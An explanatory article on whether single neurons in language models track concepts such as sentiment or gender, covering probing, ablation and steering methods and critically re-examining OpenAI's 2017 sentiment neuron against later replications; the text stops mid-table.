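# Single neurons that track gender or sentiment in language models, and how well the findings hold up

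## What a neuron is and how researchers match one to a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers call each of these a neuron, or unit. Most neurons seem to respond to many unrelated things, but a few appear to track a concept that a person would recognise. The best-known example is the sentiment neuron, a single unit in OpenAI's model of Amazon product reviews, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Other researchers have since reported neurons that track gender.

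The claim that a neuron stands for gender can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Such claims matter because if single neurons stood for single concepts, people could inspect a model by reading its neurons and correct it by editing them.

### From text to the next token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words or, in some older models, single bytes. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At each position in the text the model ends up with a vector (a list of numbers), which it multiplies by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token $w$ a score $z_w$, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

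$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the model's output probabilities. If the logit of "she" rises by 1 and the logit of "he" stays the same, the odds of "she" against "he" increase by a factor of about 2.7.

Training runs the model over a huge body of text and slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text for sentiment or gender, so a neuron that tracks either one is a by-product of learning to predict text. After training, the weights stay fixed, but each neuron's activation, its value at a given point in the text, changes from token to token.

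### Neurons in two kinds of network

Researchers use the word "neuron" loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, so two papers about "neurons" may concern quite different values inside a model. Two kinds of neuron matter most for sentiment and gender.

The older kind sits in a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size along with it. *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* (2015) gives the usual account: each memory cell has an internal state and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. In a common form the cell state $s_t$ and the output $h_t$ are

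$$s_t = f_t\, s_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(s_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the candidate new value, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much is passed to the rest of the network. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, a cell can hold its value over a long run of text. The cell state is therefore a plausible place to store information that changes slowly, such as whether a reviewer is pleased.

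Newer language models are mostly transformers, which keep a separate vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding (its entry in a learned table), and each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. Feed-forward (or MLP) layers work on each position separately, and "neuron" in a transformer normally means one hidden value of a feed-forward layer.

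Each such neuron has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both fixed after training. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the layer's output for a residual-stream vector $x$ as a sum over its neurons (leaving out some constant terms):

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

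The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how strongly $x$ points along the neuron's input vector. The function $f$ lets large positive values through and sets negative ones to zero or close to it. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation, and the layer adds $m_i$ times $v_i$ to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore separately study which text makes $m_i$ large and what change $v_i$ then causes.

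Llama and other recent models use gated layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives the activation as $\sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$. In GPT-2 an activation can fall only slightly below zero, but in a gated layer it can be strongly negative. The layer then subtracts the neuron's output vector instead of adding it, so one neuron could raise "she" on some texts and "he" on others, depending on the sign of its activation.

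Researchers look for concepts in these hidden values rather than in the residual stream because each hidden value is computed separately by $f$, while the residual stream's individual coordinates have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, take this difference as a reason to think that single neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. A neuron may still not match a single concept, because a network may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons and can then pack several into the same ones. Researchers call this superposition. It results in polysemantic neurons, each of which responds to several unrelated things.

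A concept may also be represented by a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, such as 0.7 times the first plus 0.5 times the second minus 0.5 times the third. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. The claim that a model has a gender neuron is therefore much stronger than the claim that it has a gender direction.

### Ways of finding a candidate

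The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, 36,864 in all, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000. With so many neurons to search, some can appear to track a concept by chance. Suppose every neuron in the small GPT-2 fired at random on half of all sentences, and a researcher compared the neurons with 20 sentences labelled male or female. About 218 neurons would still match the "female" label on at least 16 of the 20. Researchers who pick the best neuron from a large pool therefore have to check it on text they didn't use to pick it.

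The simplest method is to run a large collection of texts through the model and read the ones that activate a given neuron most strongly. A person or another language model then labels what those texts have in common. This method leaves out texts that activate the neuron more weakly, which may be far more numerous and quite different in kind. The label also depends on the collection, since a pattern can only appear if the texts contain it. For this reason, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing each neuron on several datasets.

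Other methods start from the concept. A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a label from the model's activations. It assigns each neuron a weight, and a sparse probe keeps most of those weights at zero. Researchers can make a probe sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$ to the quantity that training minimises, where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This penalty pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is, so weights that barely improve the fit end up at exactly zero. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many weights small but not zero. Gurnee and colleagues instead set a hard limit of $k$ neurons per probe, and with $k=1$ the task is to find the single neuron that best predicts the label.

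If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe trained with an L1 penalty tends to select one and drop the other, so a neuron the probe leaves out may still be relevant. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) combines the L1 and L2 penalties partly to avoid this. The choice of comparison sentences matters at least as much. A probe trained to separate sentences about women from random sentences may well select a neuron that responds to people in general, and only a comparison with sentences about men would reveal this.

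Researchers can also compare averages instead of using a classifier. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) take each neuron's mean activation on two sets of text and rank the neurons by the difference. This is fast, but it ignores how much a neuron's activations vary within each set. For example, one neuron might average 5.0 on female words and 4.0 on male words, with values scattered three units either way, while another averages 0.9 and 0.1 with hardly any scatter. The first would rank higher because its averages are further apart, even though the second separates the two sets far better.

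The logit lens uses a neuron's output vector and needs no text. Researchers multiply the vector by the matrix the model uses to produce its final logits, then see which tokens score highest and lowest. If "she" scores 0.5 and "he" scores −0.5, an activation of 2 adds 1 to the logit for "she" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "he", which multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by about 7.4. This calculation covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Later layers also process the neuron's output, and the lens misses any effect that has. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the logit lens unreliable and names BLOOM and GPT Neo as models where it fails.

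Finally, researchers can intervene by changing the activation while the model runs and seeing what happens to the output. Ablation removes the neuron's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. But zero isn't always neutral. If a neuron sits at 3.0 on ordinary text and rises to 3.4 on female words, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on, and the damage may have little to do with gender. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mostly use mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's current value with its average. Researchers can also steer the text in one direction by fixing or shifting the activation as the model writes. Another option is to swap in the value that the neuron took on a different text.

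Testing every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers often estimate the effects first. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) multiply each activation by the rate at which the log-probability of the model's top token changes with it, then take the absolute value. This estimate assumes that the network responds linearly to changes from its current state, so it can be wrong when those changes are large.

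### Five claims that need separate tests

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens, 50 are "she". A neuron fires, meaning its activation passes a chosen threshold, on 40 of those 50 and on 160 of the other 950. It therefore fires on 80% of the "she" tokens, but only 20% of the tokens it fires on are "she".

**Selectivity** is the extent to which a neuron fires on the concept and nothing else. This neuron has a recall of 80% (40 of the 50 uses of "she") but a precision of only 20% (40 of the 200 tokens on which it fires). A researcher who looked only at its firings on "she" would think it excellent. If the other 160 tokens are words like "her", "sister" and "actress", the label was too narrow and the neuron tracks female words. The neuron is polysemantic if it also fires on unrelated tokens such as semicolons and French verbs.

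Precision also depends on the test text. On a balanced set of 500 uses of "she" and 500 other tokens, the same neuron firing at the same rates would have a precision of 83%. Many probing datasets are balanced this way, unlike ordinary text. Papers also differ in how they apply the terms "precision" and "recall". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) score the written label as a prediction of the neuron, whereas Gurnee and colleagues score the neuron-based probe as a detector of the concept. Under Huang and colleagues' convention, this neuron has a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%.

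**Sufficiency** means that the concept can be read from this neuron alone. Suppose that 50 of the other 950 tokens are "he", and that the neuron fires on just 2 of them. A threshold on this neuron then tells "she" from "he" with 88% accuracy, getting 40 of the 50 "she" tokens and 48 of the 50 "he" tokens right. So an unselective neuron can be close to sufficient if the task leaves out the other tokens that activate it. The natural comparison is a linear probe on all the neurons. If the probe reaches 90%, the single neuron holds nearly everything a linear classifier can find, but if it reaches 99%, the other neurons hold a good deal more. Shilov and colleagues use "sufficient" in a causal sense, for a group of neurons that largely preserves the model's prediction when they ablate nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers. A neuron could pass either test and fail the other.

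**Necessity** means that performance falls when researchers remove, or ablate, the neuron. Ablating neurons one at a time can miss a mechanism that contains redundant neurons. For example, a model might give "she" a probability of 0.60 after "My sister said that", and ablating one neuron might lower it only to 0.58. If two other neurons write almost the same output vector, ablating all three together might lower it to 0.25. Researchers also need to compare a large drop with the effect of removing randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, and to test the ablation on text unrelated to gender, because a neuron whose removal harms predictions on all kinds of text isn't a gender neuron in any useful sense.

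**Effect on output** is how the model's output changes when someone changes the neuron's activation. Holding the invented neuron at five times its usual maximum might raise the probability of "she" after "The engineer said that" from 0.05 to 0.40, even though removing the neuron did almost nothing. A neuron may also track gender perfectly while no later layer uses it, so steering it does nothing. Antverg and Belinkov distinguish between information that a model encodes and information that it uses, and even an accurate probe can only establish that the information is encoded. Steering is limited too, because setting a neuron to five times its normal maximum shows what it can do at that level, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text.

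**Recurrence** means that a matching neuron also appears in another model, or in the same model retrained from a different random start. A neuron's position doesn't help identify its match, because shuffling the neurons within a feed-forward layer, together with their vectors, doesn't change what the layer computes. Neuron 512 in one run therefore has no particular relationship to neuron 512 in the next. Dalvi and colleagues match neurons by behaviour instead. They run the same text through separately trained models and, for each neuron, look for the highest correlation with any neuron in another model. If the invented neuron's best match had a correlation of 0.85 in a second run but only 0.20 in a third, the third model might still reliably distinguish "she" from "he", using a direction spread over many neurons.

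## The sentiment neuron OpenAI found in 2017

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI came across the sentiment neuron while testing whether a model trained only to predict text would learn features useful for other tasks. Their main test was sentiment. Earlier general-purpose sentence models had done poorly at judging product reviews, perhaps because they were trained on novels, so the team trained its model on reviews, where sentiment matters far more than in most writing.

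### The model

OpenAI trained the model on 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014. The reviews total about 38 billion bytes, or roughly 460 bytes each. The model reads one byte at a time, usually one character in English, and predicts the next byte.

The network is a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. An ordinary LSTM computes its gates from the current input $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. The multiplicative kind first combines the two,

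$$m_t = (W_{mx}\, x_t) \odot (W_{mh}\, h_{t-1})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and then uses $m_t$ wherever the ordinary version would use $h_{t-1}$. Each possible byte can therefore rescale the previous output in its own way before the gates act. Radford and colleagues chose this design because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM of the same size.

Training took about a month on four graphics processors and made one pass through the reviews. The model learned from stretches of 256 bytes but carried its state from one stretch to the next, so it could retain information across stretches. It ended at 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to giving the correct next byte a typical probability of about 0.46. Guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes would score 8 bits. The team also published the trained weights, in *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering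 Sentiment*, so outsiders could later examine the same unit.

### From a review to a single unit

To turn a review into features, the researchers set the model's state to zero, ran the whole text through it and kept the 4,096 cell-state values that remained after the last byte. In the 2017 version of the method they also passed each value through a tanh function, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. A text of any length thus becomes a list of 4,096 numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{4096}$. A logistic regression then predicts the label:

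$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \theta_j x_j)}}$$

The researchers fitted the weights $\theta_j$ on labelled reviews with an L1 penalty. They had picked L1 over L2 simply because it worked better when labels were scarce. That was a clue, since an L1 penalty helps most when the majority of features are irrelevant. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that announced the result, the classifier used "surprisingly few" of the units. When the team compared the weights across several datasets, one unit stood out. (It is number 2388 in the released model, as Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, worked out a month later.)

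So the model learned the unit without any sentiment labels, but the researchers needed labels to find it.

They then looked at the unit's final value on IMDB film reviews. A histogram of these values has two peaks, one for negative and one for positive reviews, with a clear gap between them. Part of that gap probably comes from the dataset. Its compilers counted ratings of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out the reviews in between, which might well have filled the middle of the histogram.

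The unit's value also changes as the model reads. Words like "best" and "horrendous" shift it sharply, and it often moves again when a sentence ends. OpenAI gives the example "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", where the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. This suggests that the unit does more than count positive and negative words. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. But they drew the six reviews they display at random from 100 that they call "high contrast", so the unit may usually track sentiment less cleanly than these examples suggest.

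### Accuracy on reviews and on other text

A threshold on this one unit correctly classified 92.30% of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, half of which are positive. Logistic regression on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

The single unit's score is strong evidence that one unit is enough to classify sentiment on this test. Chance can't explain the score, even though the unit was chosen from 4,096 candidates. On a balanced test of this size, a unit unrelated to sentiment would almost certainly score between 48% and 52%. The unit also slightly outperformed a strong supervised classifier based on short word sequences, which scored 91.87%.

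IMDB is the only dataset on which Radford and colleagues give separate scores for the unit and for the full set. Their other results all use the full set:

| Test | All 4,096 units | Best competing result they list |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences, positive or negative | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Product review sentences, positive or negative | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 91.8% | 90.2% |
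| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, fine-grained | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp business reviews | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Polarity of opinions (MPQA dataset) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Relatedness of two sentences (correlation) | 0.792 | 0.868 |

OpenAI's main result was on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. The previous best score, 90.2%, came from an ensemble of 30 models. OpenAI's classifier matched that ensemble with 232 labelled examples and matched an older neural network with 11, whereas both earlier systems had trained on 6,920. The product-review score deserves some caution because those sentences come from Amazon and, as the researchers acknowledge, almost certainly overlap with the training text.

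If the classifier relies mostly on one feature, it has to learn little more than where to put a threshold, which would explain why it needs so few labels. This may also explain an odd result on Yelp reviews of local businesses, where accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. With all the labels, the classifier did slightly worse than a linear model that used the 500,000 most common word sequences.

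Radford and colleagues call this a "capacity ceiling" and suggest several causes. A model trained on product reviews may have learned little about hospitality or location, which matter for restaurants and hotels. A byte-level model may also focus on the last few sentences of a long review. Finally, a linear classifier on fixed features eventually stops improving with more labels, while a model that can adjust its features keeps improving.

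The features were much less impressive on text other than reviews. On the relatedness test, which includes sentences such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", the model scored 0.792, well below the 0.858 of an older sentence model trained on novels. These scores are for the whole set of features, so they don't show how the sentiment unit behaves on such text. It might stay near zero on a sentence about a sea turtle, or it might respond to something unrelated to opinion, and the study includes no test of this selectivity.

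### Steering the model with one unit

The model can also write reviews one byte at a time, choosing each byte from its own predictions. To test steering, the researchers held the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote, and they published five random samples for each setting. One sample written at +1 begins "Best hammock ever!", and one written at −1 includes the phrase "A waste of time and money."

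The negative samples are less consistent than the positive ones. All five contain something negative, but three open with praise, such as "Great little item" or "great product but no seller". Radford and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data contains more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

This imbalance also affects how strong the samples are as evidence. Suppose the model, left alone, wrote five positive reviews for every negative one. It would then write five positive reviews in a row about 40% of the time by chance, so the positive samples are very weak evidence that the unit did anything. It would write five negative reviews in a row only about once in 7,800 tries, so the five negative samples are good evidence of an effect if they all really count as negative reviews.

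The ten short texts don't show how large the effect is, or whether steering works 70% of the time or 99%. The researchers give no samples from the unsteered model, and they don't report how often steering worked or what happens when another unit is held at the same values.

Radford and colleagues also set a different value from the one they read. Their classifier uses the cell state $s_t$, but in a later version of the manuscript they say they fixed the unit's "hidden state", which normally means the output $h_t = o_t \tanh(s_t)$. Both factors are smaller than 1 in size, so the output can approach +1 or −1 but never reach either. Holding the output at one of these values for every byte also overrides the output gate $o_t$, which normally varies from byte to byte, so the test may overstate what the unit does in normal use.

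The unit's output contributes directly to the next prediction, but it also enters $m_{t+1}$ and, through that, affects the gates of all 4,096 cells. Some of the change in tone may therefore come from other units that respond to it.

### How much of the sentiment information is in one unit

Radford and colleagues write that the 0.58-point gap on IMDB suggests that "almost all information the model retains" about sentiment is in a single number. OpenAI's blog post drops the hedge and states that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

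I think the most natural reading of that claim is that the other units hold very little sentiment information, and the gap can't establish this. Write $Y$ for the label, $S$ for the sentiment unit and $R$ for the other 4,095 units. The information that all the units together carry about the label splits into two parts:

$$I(Y; S, R) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; R \mid S)$$

The last term is the information the other units add once $S$ is known. Accuracy is only a rough measure of information, but a small gap suggests that this term is small, at least for what a linear classifier can extract. The claim of exclusivity is instead about $I(Y; R)$, the information the other units carry on their own. That could be nearly as large as $I(Y; S)$ if they mostly repeat the information in the sentiment unit.

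A hypothetical case shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose each of the other 4,095 units held a copy of the sentiment unit's value plus independent noise ten times as large as the copy's own spread within either class of review. If all the distributions were bell-shaped, any one of these units would classify only about 56% of reviews correctly, and nobody inspecting it would call it a sentiment neuron. A classifier that averaged all 4,095 would get about 92.1%. Adding them to the sentiment unit would not improve accuracy, because they would only repeat its value, including its mistakes. The gap would be zero, even though the other units together held nearly all of the sentiment unit's information.

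Other units in an LSTM could plausibly carry copies of the sentiment unit's signal, since every cell receives that unit's output at the next step. The L1 penalty would tend to hide such copies.

To test directly whether only the sentiment unit encodes sentiment, one could train a new classifier on the other 4,095 units and see how far accuracy falls. A drop to 60% would support that idea, but a drop to only 92% would rule it out. The 2017 study doesn't include this test. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that 100 random units could outperform the sentiment neuron.

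The full classifier got 145 more reviews right than the single unit, but it may have corrected many more than 145 of the unit's 1,925 mistakes while making new ones. Both scores also measure only one task, sorting strongly worded film reviews into two groups. A model could store which aspect of a product the reviewer disliked, or how mixed the verdict was, without either score changing much.

### Why the unit may have formed

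Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represents sentiment so cleanly, and they offer two guesses. One is that sentiment helps to predict reviews. Suppose the next word is either "great" or "terrible" and the nearby words give no hint. A model that hasn't tracked the reviewer's mood can do no better than 50/50, which gives a loss of 1 bit. If the mood makes one of the words 90% likely, a model that has tracked it can lower its average loss to about 0.47 bits. It can gain again at the next such word, so training favors a model that carries sentiment through the review.

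This explains why a model would track sentiment, but not why it would use a single unit instead of a direction spread over hundreds. The other guess addresses that. An LSTM's gates work element by element, so each forget gate multiplies only the value of its own cell. If a model stored sentiment and the current topic as two different mixtures of the same two cells, closing a gate to clear the topic at the end of a sentence would also erase part of the sentiment. With a separate cell for each, the model can close one gate and keep the other open. Information that has to last for a whole review may therefore be easier to manage in its own cell. The researchers also point to earlier LSTMs with units that track the position within a line or whether the text is inside a quotation, and they see the sentiment unit as a scaled-up example of the same thing.

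Later work gives the second guess some support. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that operations on individual units create a "privileged basis", which encourages features to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress and reconstruct images. He designed activation functions that singled out directions other than the individual units. After training, the networks' activations clustered around those directions rather than around the units. This is good evidence that element-wise functions can cause the alignment, although these networks had no LSTM gates and didn't process text.

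Element-wise gates can't be the whole explanation, because they act on all 4,096 units and Radford and colleagues report only one that clearly tracks sentiment. How common and useful a feature is may also matter. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the others. It packed several features into shared dimensions only when they became rare. Almost every product review expresses an opinion, so sentiment is both common and useful in Amazon reviews, and a model trained on them may be unusually likely to have a neuron devoted to it.

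## Retraining the 2017 model and removing its sentiment neuron

If the sentiment neuron formed because sentiment is so useful for predicting reviews, a new model trained on the same reviews should form one too. Radford and colleagues tested this in the later version of their manuscript by training a second model with the same settings, except for how they parameterised the weights. They used a validation set to pick the neuron that best classified sentiment. It scored 92.42% on the IMDB test reviews, against 92.30% for the original neuron, a difference of 30 reviews in 25,000. They call the sentiment neuron an example of a "convergent representation", meaning one that forms in separate training runs.

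This shows that both models have a unit that classifies sentiment equally well, but the two units may behave differently in detail. Radford and colleagues don't report whether the units' activations rise and fall together on the same text, which is how Dalvi and colleagues match neurons, or whether the units misclassify the same reviews. With these scores, the units could disagree on anywhere from almost none to 15% of the reviews.

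### Other teams' retrained models

NVIDIA also retrained the model, and the notes to its code, *sentiment discovery*, give one retrained model's results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A classifier with an L1 penalty used 107 of the 4,096 units and reached 91.27% accuracy, while the best single unit reached 86.71%. That unit is number 1285 and OpenAI's is number 2388, but the numbering is arbitrary. NVIDIA's team also noticed that the unit goes up for positive text in some training runs and for negative text in others. Donnelly and Roegiest, of Kira Systems, retrained the model too and found a strongly predictive unit with the opposite sign to OpenAI's.

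The opposite sign doesn't weaken the match, because the sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary. An LSTM computes a cell's candidate value $g_t$ by applying tanh to a weighted sum, and $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$. Flipping the sign of every weight (and any constant) that feeds into $g_t$ therefore flips the sign of the cell's state and output. Also flipping the weights that the rest of the network applies to that output cancels the change, so the network makes exactly the same predictions. Random starting weights favour neither sign, so about half of all training runs should end up with each.

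NVIDIA went on to train the 4,096-unit model more than 20 times, mainly to find out how far many processors working in parallel could shorten the training. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, got it down from a month to about four hours on 128 graphics processors. They give sentiment accuracy only for all the units together, so their runs can't show how often a single strong unit appears. But some of the runs went badly, and those are informative. The runs below each made one pass through the Amazon reviews, with different batch sizes and learning rates:

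| Bits per byte (lower is better) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 1.175 | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| 1.254 | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |

Models that predict text poorly hold much less usable information about sentiment. This fits the idea that a model learns sentiment because doing so helps it predict text, and probably only after it has learned easier things such as spelling and common phrases.

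In a 2018 bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk varied the amount of training data instead. She trained LSTMs of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit appeared with 0.2 million reviews, but one did with more data. Her model was an ordinary LSTM, so the neuron doesn't depend on OpenAI's multiplicative design. Using all units, her system reached about 87% on the Stanford set, compared with OpenAI's 91.8%.

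It's hard to say why the smallest dataset produced no unit, because each model made a single pass through its data, so a model with fewer reviews also had less training. Given Puri and colleagues' failed runs, the models trained on less data may have learned little about sentiment, whether concentrated in one unit or spread across many.

Denk also looked for units that track other concepts. In preliminary tests with 1,024 units, a model trained on 23,220 emails had a unit that identified spam with 87% accuracy, against 91% for all the units together. This model had far fewer training texts than 0.2 million reviews, although it was trained on them five times over. Spam may be easier to detect because it differs from ordinary email in vocabulary and layout. A model trained on 57,650 song lyrics did much worse at telling happy songs from sad ones, with 62% accuracy for all its units together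 and 61% for the best one. That one-point gap is nearly as small as OpenAI's 0.58 on IMDB, but it isn't good evidence of a mood neuron, because a small gap is meaningful only when the full set of units does well.

### Steering a retrained model

OpenAI published ten steered samples and no unsteered ones, so the size of the steering effect was unknown. Adelani, Mai and colleagues provided a comparison in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019). They built a 4,096-unit model using NVIDIA's code, prompted it with 1,000 real reviews from each of two sites, and generated 20 new reviews from each prompt. They then used a separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as its prompt.

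On Amazon reviews, the sentiment matched 63.2% of the time without steering and 70.7% of the time when the researchers steered the model by fixing its sentiment neuron at +1 or −1. The difference is about five standard errors, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. On Yelp reviews, the match rate was 71.0% without steering and 70.1% with it, so steering had no detectable effect.

This is much weaker control than OpenAI's samples suggest. If fixing the neuron's value fully determined the sentiment, the match rate should have been above 90% on both sites. The weak effect may be partly due to the model, which Adelani and colleagues note did well only on food and restaurants. In one example, it responded to a prompt about a shirt with a restaurant review. A better-trained model might show a stronger effect, but the best available measurement is a gain of 7.5 points on one site and none on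 the other.

### Removing the neuron from the classifier

The 2017 study left open how much sentiment information the other 4,095 units hold. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on those units alone for each of four datasets, using the weights that OpenAI had released:

| Features given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Film review sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
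| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowers accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and the other units together are more accurate than the neuron alone on all four datasets. So the strong reading of OpenAI's claim, that almost all the sentiment information is in one unit and hardly any is elsewhere, is false.

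In the last row, the neuron alone falls 0.8 points short of the full set on IMDB, close to the original 0.58-point gap, but about 3 points short on the other three datasets. On the Stanford dataset, that means about 39% more mistakes. Radford and colleagues had reported the comparison only for IMDB, where the gap is smallest. IMDB reviews are long, and reviewers tend to repeat a strong opinion several times, which may give a single neuron more chances to detect the sentiment correctly.

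Donnelly and Roegiest go further and suggest that the neuron can reduce accuracy, because the Stanford score rises from 91.76% to 91.87% without it. The evidence for this is very weak. Their percentages fit the standard test set of 1,821 sentences, on which the rise amounts to two more sentences classified correctly. They also removed each of the 4,096 units in turn, and the best result was 92.15%, or seven more correct sentences than with all the units. With that many attempts, a few extra correct answers are to be expected by chance. When they removed several of these supposedly harmful units together, accuracy didn't improve substantially, as one would also expect if most of the gains were luck.

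A more important limit of the experiment is that Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs after the language model had already read the text. The neuron worked normally during that reading, so the other units may hold sentiment information only because they received it from that neuron.

None of the studies described here tests whether the language model needs the neuron. To test this, researchers would have to hold the neuron at a neutral value at every step and measure how much worse the model predicts reviews. They could then train a new classifier on the other units. If its accuracy fell to, say, 70%, those units had mostly been copying the sentiment neuron, but if it stayed near 91%, the model also tracks sentiment in some other way.

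### One neuron against 100 random ones

Donnelly and Roegiest tested how widely the sentiment information is spread by training 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford set, each time using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose 88.52% accuracy falls in the lower tail of their roughly bell-shaped distribution. The neuron's presence in some groups can't explain this result, because only about 24 of the 1,000 groups would include it by chance.

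Comparing a random group of 100 units with the sentiment neuron is a fair way to test whether the other units hold much sentiment information, and they clearly do. It isn't a fair test of whether the sentiment neuron is special, because a classifier can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose 100 units each have bell-shaped values and independent noise, and each one alone classifies only 55% of sentences correctly. A classifier that added them up would reach about 89.6%, slightly more than the sentiment neuron.

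It is fairer to compare single units with each other. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a separate classifier on each unit, and they report that some other units "rival" the sentiment neuron while many predict sentiment poorly. If so, the neuron is one of a small group of strong units, and it may stand out in OpenAI's classifier partly because the L1 penalty pushed the weights of the others toward zero.

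A useful control would have been 100 random units from an untrained network of the same size. Even with random weights, those units would carry some information about the last few words that a classifier could use. Without that control, it's unclear how much of the random groups' accuracy comes from what the model learned about sentiment.

The classifiers trained on 100 units also use a direction in the model's activations. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) describes sentiment in transformers as a direction.

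### Adding one word to the end of a review

OpenAI's classifier uses the state that remains after the last byte, so the end of a text may count for too much. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example. They compared the final state with the average of the cell states over the whole text:

| Test | Final state | Average over the text |
|---|---|---|
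| Stanford set, nothing added | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| Stanford set, "Wonderful" added | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| Stanford set, "Terrible" added | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB, nothing added | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB, one positive word added | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDB, ten positive words added | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| IMDB, ten negative words added | 53.17% | 92.68% |

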